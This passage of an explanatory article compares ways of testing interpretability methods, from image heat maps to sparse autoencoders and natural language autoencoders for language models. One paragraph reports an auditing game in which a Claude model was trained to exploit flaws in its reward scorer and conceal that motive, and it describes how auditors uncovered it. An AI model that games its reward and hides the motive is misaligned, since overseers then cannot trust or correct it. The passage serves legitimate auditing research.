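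They scored each map by combining precision, the share of the map's strength that falls on relevant pixels, with recall, how fully the map covers those pixels. A combined score below 0.5 counted as a failure. Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline but passed with the background's true colour, a grey so dark (20 out of 255) that it is hard to tell from black. With this grey as the baseline, background pixels match it exactly and so get zero attribution.

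LIME's result depended on the segmentation program that drew its superpixels. LIME failed with the Felzenszwalb program, scored between 0.5 and 0.6 with Quickshift, and scored above 0.6 with SAM, a large learned segmentation model. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for better segmentation to improve LIME.

That advice may not hold for photographs, because in Buono and colleagues' images the visible outline of each patch is also the exact border of what matters. A program that finds outlines well is therefore bound to do well on them.

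A failure in this setting is more informative than a pass. A method that is supposed to work on any convolutional network should work on this one, but success at counting colours is only weak evidence that the method works on a trained network. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction and acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one.

### Finding the right object

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, tried to control which parts of an image a trained network needed. The network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" about computer-drawn scenes with three to ten simple objects. The right map should highlight that sphere. A question about another object in the same picture should move the highlight to that object, so a method that traces every edge can't do well.

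They tested ten explanation methods on 39,761 such questions, of which the network answered 98.2 percent correctly. For the correctly answered questions, the table gives the average share of each map's total strength that fell on the object the question was about and on any object.

| Method | Object in question | Any object |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 |
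| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 |

This is nearly the opposite of what the randomization tests found, where guided backpropagation did badly and Grad-CAM passed. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomizing a network takes the test too far from the prediction being explained. But the two results are compatible, because guided backpropagation can favour the right object and still copy its edges from the picture, as with the espresso and the baboon. The known answer here covers only which object the network used, not which of the object's edges.

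Grad-CAM's low score comes partly from its coarse grid. In 128-by-128-pixel pictures, the share on the right object rose from 0.09 to 0.29 for objects larger than 1,000 pixels.

The scores are also best cases, because Arras and colleagues tried several variants of each method and reported the one that did best on the benchmark. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with a baseline set to the average colour of the training pictures, but only 0.27 with a black baseline. Someone with an ordinary classifier can't choose a variant this way, because they have no right answers to compare it against.

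The right answers are also partly assumed, because the network could have learned to use something else. As a check, Arras and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself, and found similar scores. It is therefore fairly safe to assume that the network used the object. But a few pixels are enough to identify a colour, so it needn't have used the object's outline.

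Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, got a firmer answer from networks trained on ordinary photographs. They put four photographs in a grid, with two of the same class in opposite corners. They gave each photograph its own copy of the network's final layers, with no connection to the other three photographs, so a class score from one couldn't depend on the others.

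Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs, although only one could affect the score. This happened because of the same averaging that made it highlight the dead strip in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network. Guided backpropagation and the other gradient methods placed almost all of their highlighting on the connected photograph, as expected when the others have no connection to the score.

### Do maps follow what is useful or what stands out?

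In a well-known success for heat maps, researchers in 2019 used LRP to explain a classifier of horses and cars. The maps highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared mostly on images of one class, and the researchers concluded that the classifier had learned to rely on it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, asked whether the maps would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it.

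They took 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and made three training sets. In the confounded set, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a pale, translucent watermark, so it helped distinguish the two classes. In the balanced set, half of each class had the watermark, so it didn't help. The third set had no watermarks. They trained small convolutional networks on each set, with five random splits of the data and five random starts.

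The networks trained on the confounded set learned the shortcut. The table gives AUROC, the chance (in percent) that a network correctly ranks a random picture from one class against a random picture from the other.

| Training set | Confounded test | Balanced test | No watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

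Clark and colleagues then made two versions of every test picture, with and without the watermark, and computed maps for both. For each map they divided the average strength per watermark pixel by the average over the whole image, so 1 means no special emphasis and 2 means twice the average. They compared five attribution methods with an ordinary edge filter and with the brightness values of the picture itself, neither of which involves a model. These are the averages for cat pictures with the watermark:

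| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, ε rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, αβ rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Raw picture | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Without the watermark, nearly all the values were close to 1. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in emphasis, depending on the method, while whether the network came from the confounded or the balanced set explained 2 to 3 percent. The difference between the two sets was in the right direction for every method, but far too small to recognise a shortcut from a single map. The strongest emphasis came from networks that had never seen a watermark in training.

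Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps depend much more on what stands out in the picture than on what is useful. A bright watermark in a heat map therefore isn't evidence that the network learned to use it as a clue.

The maps may still have been faithful, because a feature can influence an output without being useful. The networks trained without watermarks did worse when watermarks appeared, falling from 89.8 to 84.7 on the confounded test, so the watermark was changing their outputs and a faithful map should highlight it. The balanced networks may also have processed the watermark to cancel it out, which Clark and colleagues call suppression. Every test picture exists with and without the watermark, so comparing each network's class score on the two versions would show how much the watermark influenced that score.

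They also dropped the signs of the scores. In the confounded networks the watermark should count as evidence for "dog", and the signs might have shown this. In randomization tests, the signs of integrated gradients depended on the network much more than the sizes did, so the measure ignores the part of the map most likely to differ between the networks.

In a follow-up experiment that is harder to dismiss, Clark and colleagues stored the same pictures with the brightness scale reversed, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. For networks trained on the confounded and balanced sets, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and the ε rule now emphasised the watermark's area less when the watermark was present. All three methods tend to give little attribution to a pixel stored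 as a number near zero, because Gradient SHAP is closely related to integrated gradients, and the ε rule to gradient times input. Deconvolution and the αβ rule still emphasised the watermark, as the edge filter did.

A separate experiment changed the lightness of entire photographs, using 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles stored as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded set, half the animals were darker than normal and half the vehicles were lighter. In the balanced set, a quarter of each class was darker and a quarter was lighter. Networks trained on the confounded set again learned the shortcut, scoring 96.8 on confounded test images and 64.3 on balanced ones.

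Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more attribution in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, whichever set the network had trained on, even though a dark picture was just as strong a clue as a light one in the confounded set. Only deconvolution behaved as a method that tracks usefulness should. For networks trained on the confounded set, it gave lightness more weight in both dark and light pictures than in normal ones, and for the other networks it showed no such change.

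These results all come from small convolutional networks, with the methods at their default settings. Grad-CAM wasn't among the methods tested. The percentages could be quite different for a large transformer. The effect of storing white as 0 should carry over better, because it follows from the method's formula. The same goes for the error caused by Grad-CAM's averaging, which appeared in several designs. Good results carry over less well. For example, LIME's success with SAM depends on outlines and relevance coinciding, and nobody knows how often they do in photographs.

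### Removing pixels and watching the score

Removal tests can use the same network and photograph that an analyst wants to explain. In deletion, a program removes parts of the image in order of their scores, highest first, and records the model's confidence after each step. A smaller area under the confidence curve is better, because confidence should fall quickly if the highest-scoring parts mattered. Insertion starts from an empty image and restores the highest-scoring parts first, so a larger area is better.

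Average Drop and Average Increase use a single step. *FeatUp* keeps the half of the photograph with the highest map scores, blurs the other half, and runs the classifier again:

$$\text{Average Drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,Y_i-O_i)}{Y_i}, \qquad \text{Average Increase} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[O_i>Y_i]$$

Here $Y_i$ is the confidence in the class for photograph $i$, and $O_i$ is the confidence after blurring. If confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.72, the drop is 10 percent. If it rises to 0.84, the drop is zero and the photograph counts as an increase. A good map should give a low Average Drop and a high Average Increase.

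The test used 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a vision transformer with a 14 by 14 grid.

| Map | Average Drop | Average Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse grid | 10.69 | 4.81 |
| Bilinear enlargement | 10.24 | 4.91 |
| FeatUp, fast version | 9.83 | 5.24 |
| FeatUp, slower version | 8.84 | 5.60 |
| Features from a larger photograph | 13.66 | 3.95 |

The gains are small. Average Increase differs between bilinear enlargement and the fast version by about seven photographs out of 2,000, or about 0.35 percentage points. At a rate near 5 percent, each figure has a standard error of about half a percentage point, although the difference is somewhat more certain because the maps were compared on the same photographs.

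Even a large gain wouldn't show that the edges came from the classifier's decision. Suppose the classifier relies on fur on the cat's back. A smooth map keeps the fur sharp but may blur the head and tail, while a map that follows the cat's outline keeps the whole animal sharp. The classifier probably stays more confident when the whole cat is sharp, so the outlined map scores better, even though the classifier's score for the original photograph didn't depend on the outline.

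A suitable control would be a map of the same area that has the photograph's outlines but no information about the classifier, such as a segmentation program's mask of the main object. If that map scored as well as *FeatUp*, high scores would mainly reflect good outlines. The slower version of *FeatUp* can get some real detail within cells from its shifted copies, but it also takes the photograph's colours as an input, so the scores can't show how much each source contributed.

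### What a hole does to the model

Blacking out a square of an image gives the network an input unlike any it was trained on. Its confidence may then fall because the square hid something important, or because the square itself is unfamiliar. To measure how this ambiguity affects removal tests, Zhang and colleagues built a second version of their colour counter, with extra channels that switch on for any unfamiliar colour and feed into the count through random connections. They ranked attribution methods by each removal test and compared each ranking with the true one.

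| Test | Rank correlation, normal network | With the reaction to unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-N checks whether the summed scores of random sets of pixels match the change in output when those pixels are removed. Random connections only crudely imitate how trained networks react to odd inputs, so the size of the fall may be different in trained networks. But insertion was unreliable even in the well-behaved network.

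Rao and colleagues point out that a removed patch may still influence the network through its shape and location. If a program blacks out exactly the pixels of a cat, it leaves a cat-shaped silhouette, which a classifier might still recognise as a cat.

A sharply outlined map can score better or worse because of its outline. In deletion, the silhouette left by the removed pixels may keep the model's confidence high, which makes the map look worse. In insertion, the map's first pixels form a cat shape on an empty background, and that shape adds to whatever the fur contributes. To measure the shape's effect, an analyst can fill the restored region with one flat colour. Any confidence that remains comes from the outline alone.

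Deletion and insertion can also favour different maps. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) tested networks that label every pixel of a photograph. A map made by masking squares one at a time did best on deletion, which is unsurprising because both methods measure how the output changes when parts of the image are removed. Broader maps did better on insertion, where a relative of Grad-CAM came first.

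### Retraining or hiding the hole

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", trains a new network on images with pixels removed, so that such images are no longer unfamiliar to it. As Arras and colleagues describe it, researchers replace the highest-scoring pixels in every image with the average colour, retrain, and compare the new network's accuracy with that of a network trained after random removal. If the map found the important pixels, accuracy should fall further than after random removal. By this test, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random scores.

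Arras and colleagues object that ROAR tests a retrained network instead of the one that needs explaining. If the original relied on a cat's ears, the retrained one can learn to use the tail, and accuracy hardly falls even though the map was right. Retraining may also make the problem with silhouettes worse. Removing the pixels that a precise map highlights leaves cat-shaped holes in the cat pictures and dog-shaped holes in the dog pictures. With thousands of examples, the new network can learn to tell the holes apart, so ROAR could penalise a map for being precise.

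ROAD, a method from 2022, skips the retraining and replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so the image looks more natural and the border of the removed area is harder to see. This is an improvement, but it adds the assumption that a missing pixel resembles those around it. A thin whisker disappears, while a large area of fur may be filled with something that still looks like fur. A diffusion model would fill the gaps more realistically, but it might redraw a removed ear.

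### The choice of filling in breast scans

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, published in September 2026, tested how much the filling matters on a medical task. The researchers trained a vision transformer on 792 breast MRI scans to classify them as no lesion, benign or malignant, and tested it on another 116. They ran deletion in steps of 5 percent for seven attribution methods and a random order, using four kinds of removal. The first two filled patches with black or white, values outside the range found in any test scan. The third used the scan's own darkest value. The fourth, attention masking, excludes the patch from attention, the step in which a transformer's tokens exchange information, so it needs no filling.

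The table shows the area under the deletion curve for the random order and three of the methods. Lower is better.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

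The best method beat a random order by only 0.009 with black filling, but by 0.176 with attention masking. Black patches apparently disrupted the network so much that it hardly mattered which parts of the image they covered. The researchers prefer attention masking for this reason, and they are probably right, since it adds no strange pixels.

They also stress that the leading method depends on what replaces the removed pixels. That claim is weaker, because the confidence intervals of gradient attention rollout and Grad-CAM overlap in every column. The model was also right on only 57 percent of the test scans, though a faithful map should describe a mediocre model as accurately as a good one.

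Grad-CAM did better than HiResCAM over the whole test set, although its map looks more diffuse in the malignant example that the researchers show. Much of its lead came from its maps being specific to a class. Averaging them over the three classes worsened Grad-CAM's result with attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the result for the random order. A class-specific attribution method can therefore look better than it is when compared with one that uses no class information.

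The test reduced each map to one score per patch before removing anything. Two maps with the same patch scores would get the same result even if they differed within the patches, so a refined map could score the same as its plain version even if all its fine edges were wrong.

### Testing one edge inside a cell

An analyst has to remove less than a whole cell to check an edge drawn inside it. Suppose a refined map shows the contour of an ear running through the middle of a 32 by 32 cell, with the ear bright and the wall beside it dark. The analyst runs the classifier once with only the half inside the contour filled, and once with only the half outside filled. A third run, with both halves filled, is also necessary.

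The changes could follow several patterns. In these invented examples, each number is the fall in the class score.

| The score depends on | Inside filled | Outside filled | Both filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ear's fur | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| The wall | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| The contour between them | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Either half, when the other is missing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Nothing in this cell | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

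The first pattern supports the refined map, and the second shows that it brightened the wrong side. In the third pattern, the edge was real and only the shading was misleading, because a network that responds to the contour loses it when either side is removed. Without the last column, this pattern would look like a failure, since neither half matters more than the other. If either half is enough on its own, removing one at a time suggests that the cell is unimportant, and only removing both together shows that it matters.

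The two halves should have about the same area. Otherwise, the larger one may matter more simply because it contains more pixels. Filling either half creates a new border along the drawn contour, so some of the disturbance is the same for both and cancels when they are compared. The rest of the disturbance depends on the filling, so a result that holds for a blur, a neighbour average and a flat colour is much safer than one that holds only for black.

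The analyst can also repeat the test with the contour in the wrong place, by mirroring it within the cell or shifting it a few pixels, and compare the halves again. Suppose the score falls by 1.5 for one half and 0.1 for the other with the drawn contour, but by 0.9 and 0.7 with the mirrored one. Then the drawn contour does separate what matters to the classifier from what doesn't. If the mirrored contour separates the halves just as well, the classifier's scores don't support the position of the drawn edge.

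One cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers 2 percent of the photograph, and removing half of it will often change the score less than the side effects of the replacement pixels do. The test therefore needs high-scoring cells from many photographs, chosen before anyone looks at the results. In a vision transformer, attention masking is the cleanest kind of removal, but it removes whole tokens, so the analyst has to fill half a patch with other pixels instead.

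An analyst could use hand-built networks to find out which filling to trust. They could adapt Zhang and colleagues' colour counter so that only one side of a known line affects the count, run the within-cell test with each filling, and see which fillings recover the line. In the version that also reacts to unfamiliar colours, even filling the uncounted side could change the answer.

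## Do tools for reading language models have the same fault?

Tools for language models usually produce words rather than pictures, either as labels for parts of the model's internal numbers or as whole sentences about them. When these tools add structure the model never used, it appears as a statement that comes from the text the model was reading, or from a second language model that wrote the description, rather than as edges copied from a photograph.

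A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token. Every layer reads this list and adds to the numbers in it. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, the list has 2,304 numbers, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things.

### Labelled features from a large dictionary

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

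$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j\, d_j$$

Researchers call each direction $d_j$ a feature; $z_j$ is its strength, and $b$ is a constant. At any one token, nearly all features have zero strength. A dictionary for Gemma-2-2B might have 73,728 features, with about 160 active at once. Training adjusts the directions, and the encoder that calculates the strengths, until $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$. The usual measure of closeness is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average list.

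The features come without labels. A language model reads passages in which a feature is strongly active and describes what they have in common. A model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other passages. The accuracy of these predictions is the interpretability score, and a high score looks like good evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model being studied learned.

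In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues had used random weights to test heat maps in the same way. The interpretability scores for the trained and random versions were nearly the same for the largest model and further apart for the smallest.

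In one fully random copy, a feature was active on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something. The random network did respond to "Stark", but the idea of authority came from the model that wrote the label.

A random network can have such features because text already has a sparse structure. Most words and topics are absent from most sentences, and a given token always enters the network as the same list of numbers. Suppose $x = Dz$, where each column of $D$ is the direction for one word or topic, and $z$ records the few that are present. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

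$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions change from $D$ to $WD$, but $z$ stays the same, so an autoencoder may still find "Stark" in the result.

Real networks also have nonlinear steps. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial sparse data through a small random network with ReLUs, the output still looked sparse. The output for plain Gaussian noise looked almost as sparse, which suggests that random networks create some of this structure themselves. Heap and colleagues leave open whether the data or the network contributes more of it in a full-sized transformer.

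In a control, the trained models received fresh random numbers for every token, so "Stark" no longer had a consistent starting list. The interpretability scores fell to about chance. But this also removes all information about the text, so the control mainly shows that the score measures how closely a feature follows the text, which a feature can do even if the network learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens, and this did separate the trained models from the random ones. In random networks, features tended to be active on only one or a few tokens in every layer, while in trained networks the spread grew in later layers. Only the trained networks had features that were active on many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. So autoencoders do find learned structure, but an average interpretability score doesn't show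 how much.

### How much better is a trained dictionary than a random one?

An analyst can also randomize the autoencoder instead of the language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, but first they tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features were known. They mixed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and made the most common features about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

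All four designs reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per token, recovered 43 percent. In an easier version, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent and the other three recovered almost none.

The recovered features were mostly the frequent ones. The most common 8 percent of the features account for about 55 percent of all activity, and the most common 43 percent account for almost 99 percent, so the features that TopK missed are too rare to affect reconstruction much. An auditor may still care about one of them, such as a feature that is active only when a model is deceiving someone. Explained variance was also the same for all four designs, even though TopK had found several times as many features as the others.

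Nobody knows the true features in real activations from Gemma-2-2B, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with partly random ones. One baseline fixed the dictionary at random directions and trained only the encoder. Another kept the encoder's weights random. A softer version of the first baseline trained the dictionary too, but kept each direction's cosine similarity with its random start at 0.8 or higher.

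The best baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability, and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90. On probing, which tests whether a single feature can identify a concept such as positive sentiment, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. On editing, they were 0.73 and 0.72. The goal of an editing test might be to make the model answer that Paris is in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French. The editing score is the average of success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts unchanged.

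These figures use whichever baseline did best on each measure. The table gives the separate results for BatchTopK at layer 12, and no single baseline comes close on every measure.

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Dictionary fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
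| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The scores also look closer than they are, because their useful range is narrow. An edit that does nothing fails to change the target fact but leaves every other fact alone, so it should score about 0.5. By that standard, the fixed random dictionary almost fails the editing test. At a later layer of Gemma, every version, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so their agreement there means very little.

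Probing scores also have a floor that doesn't depend on the autoencoder. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of eight measures for sparse autoencoders, reports a score of 0.65 for probing the raw activations of the same layer. If the set-ups are comparable, two of the three baselines score no higher than the raw activations, and the trained autoencoder scores 0.07 higher.

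The near-random dictionary, which produced the strongest results, isn't very random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a dictionary held this close to its start has practically no chance of containing any given true direction. But a direction can be useful without matching a true feature exactly. It can have a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and 0.6 with a true feature at right angles to that start, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fixed dictionary is therefore a cleaner test of what random directions can do.

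In repeated runs, the fully trained autoencoders significantly beat the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, so Korznikov and colleagues go too far when they say their baselines "match" them. They are still right in their more careful conclusion that good scores on these measures don't establish that an autoencoder found the model's real features.

Other measures may be harder for a random dictionary to satisfy. One in *SAEBench* starts with a classifier that confuses a person's profession with their gender. It removes a few features related to gender and checks whether the classifier then identifies professions more accurately, which requires the autoencoder to isolate gender in a small group of features. Karvonen and colleagues found differences of 30 to 40 percent between autoencoder designs on this measure and on another that checks for features with unexplained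 gaps. Korznikov and colleagues didn't run their random baselines on either measure.

They also tested partly random versions of TopK, and these again scored close to the fully trained one. They conclude that TopK's success on artificial data came from the simplified set-up. But that conclusion doesn't follow from this result, because their main argument is that these measures can't detect whether an autoencoder has recovered the true features. TopK also recovered features best on a second artificial benchmark, which had more realistic correlations between features.

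### Does a verbalizer describe the model or the text?

A verbalizer is a language model that receives the activations of another model, called the target, and describes them in words. It can express more than a list of features can, but it also draws on its own knowledge. Suppose the target has read "United States", and someone asks the verbalizer for the currency. If it answers "dollar", the target's activations may have contained the dollar, or they may have contained only the country's name and the verbalizer supplied the currency.

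*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared verbalizers with a model that saw only the input text. Both answered six sets of questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. With Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, a verbalizer trained to answer questions about activations averaged 64 percent correct, as did the text-only model. With Ministral, the verbalizer scored 61 percent and the text-only model 68. An untrained verbalizer did much worse in both cases.

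Because of the tie, we can't tell from these questions whether the verbalizer read the target's knowledge or only recovered the input text. To check whether it could have answered from recovered text, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations, then asked an ordinary language model to answer from the reconstruction. When the reconstruction used the activations for all tokens, this method did about as well as the verbalizer on most of the six sets.

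The researchers then invented people with favourite foods, sports and drinks, and trained the target on their biographies. In one version, each person's tastes matched the background their name suggested, and the verbalizer named the right country for 72 percent of them. After they shuffled the facts among the people and trained a new target, this fell to 3 percent. The verbalizer's answers fitted the original facts better than the shuffled facts the new target had learned. This is the clearest evidence in the study that a verbalizer's answers can come from its own biases rather than from the model it should describe.

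The verbalizers got nothing right about people with made-up countries and foods, but this result is harder to interpret because the activations may not have contained the facts in a readable form. In a related experiment with fewer possible answers, a simple linear readout of the target's activations was right only 18 to 38 percent of the time. Li and colleagues also gave a verbalizer knowledge that the target lacked, and it correctly answered 12 to 45 percent of questions about people the target had never encountered. Guessing would explain some of that, because each question had at most ten possible answers.

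### Training descriptions by turning them back into activations

Most earlier verbalizers learned from questions with known answers. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, don't need such answers. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe it, an NLA has two modules, both of which start as copies of the target model. The activation verbalizer (AV) turns one activation into a few short paragraphs. The activation reconstructor (AR) receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the average squared error of the round trip:

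$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h)) \big\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $h$ is the whole list of numbers for one token at one layer. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by trial and error, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

The verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word, so at first it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which they show Claude Opus 4.5 pieces of text, ask what a language model might be thinking at the end of each, and train both modules on the answers. Claude sees only the text, not the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The warm start reaches an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4, and training on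 the round trip raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions also become more informative, using five tasks where they knew roughly what an activation should contain. The descriptions improved during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only a little. On one classification task, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent. They note that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tasks have the same weakness that Li and colleagues found in earlier evaluations.

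Better evidence comes from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the model to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of a few activations than when it read the document itself. So an NLA can bring out information that a model doesn't give when asked. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better from the documents alone, so some readers can get this information from the text.

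NLAs also helped in an auditing game. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an automated auditor with an NLA but no access to the training data found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

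In this game, the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained the hidden knowledge. It may have supplied some of that knowledge itself instead of reading it from the activations. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what the model learned, because the knowledge came from the audited model either way. It matters more when the question is whether the model's activations represented the flaws as it generated a particular word.

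### Why can a false description reconstruct the activation?

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text given to the target model. For a poem about a carrot, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. On ordinary text, 64 percent of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a passage's theme were right, compared with 28 percent of its claims about named people or things and 24 percent of its claims about details. Many false claims were still close to the subject, such as a wrong source given for a passage on Korean history.

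Good reconstruction doesn't prevent this, because the two modules only need to agree with each other. Suppose the verbalizer writes "dog" for every activation about cats and "cat" for every activation about dogs. If the reconstructor learns the same swap, it returns the right activation each time, although every description is false. More generally, if $\sigma$ is any reversible change of wording, then

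$$\mathrm{AR}\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(\mathrm{AV}(h)))\big) = \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h))$$

so the training error stays the same. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make this argument in general terms: a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Even so, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) observes that reconstruction quality remains the main criterion that users of NLAs apply.

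In practice, the modules start as language models that already use "cat" in its ordinary sense, and the warm start trains them to write ordinary descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. These results rule out codes that depend on exact wording, but not a code that uses "dog" to mean "cat", because it would survive translation into French.

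Researchers tested how much the warm start matters by training NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and changing only Claude's starting descriptions. In one run, every description ended with a sentence demanding that Carthage be destroyed. Training on the round trip removed the sentence in fewer than 100 steps, presumably because it took up space and carried no information about the activation. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into its descriptions, mentions fell to 9 percent within 100 steps and to 0.6 percent within 200.

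In another run, they told Claude to make every statement false. The table compares the resulting NLA with one that had a normal start. A separate Claude model judged whether the claims were true of the text.

| Starting descriptions | Explained variance, start | Explained variance, end | True claims, start | True claims, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

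After training, the two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one made true claims about ten times as often as the other. Training removed text that carried no information, but it didn't correct false descriptions.

The false descriptions probably still contained some useful information. Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when it invented everything else, and the trained NLAs did the same. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph, which covers the last token, reached an explained variance of 0.67. So a correct last word and a vague theme may be enough for most of the reconstruction, even if the other sentences are wrong. The experiment used a small model and little data, and its normal NLA was far less accurate than Anthropic's for Opus 4.6, so the percentages may not apply to large models.

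The evidence conflicts on whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased during standard training, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour.

Chen traces part of this to the reconstructor making a single prediction for each description. Suppose the activations that fit one description are −1 or 1, equally often, while those that fit another are 0 three-quarters of the time and −2 or 2 an eighth of the time each. The best prediction is 0 for both, and the average squared error is 1 for both, so training can't reward the verbalizer for telling them apart. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description.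 It kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details in three families of models.

Bazzani and Mossing instead added a short final training phase in which a language model acted as judge, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. This made the checkable claims considerably more accurate, but using the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. The judge can only check claims against the text, so claims about the described model's reasoning may not have improved.

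### Checking the findings about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they then check by other means. They look for themes that recur over several tokens, because repeated claims are more often true.

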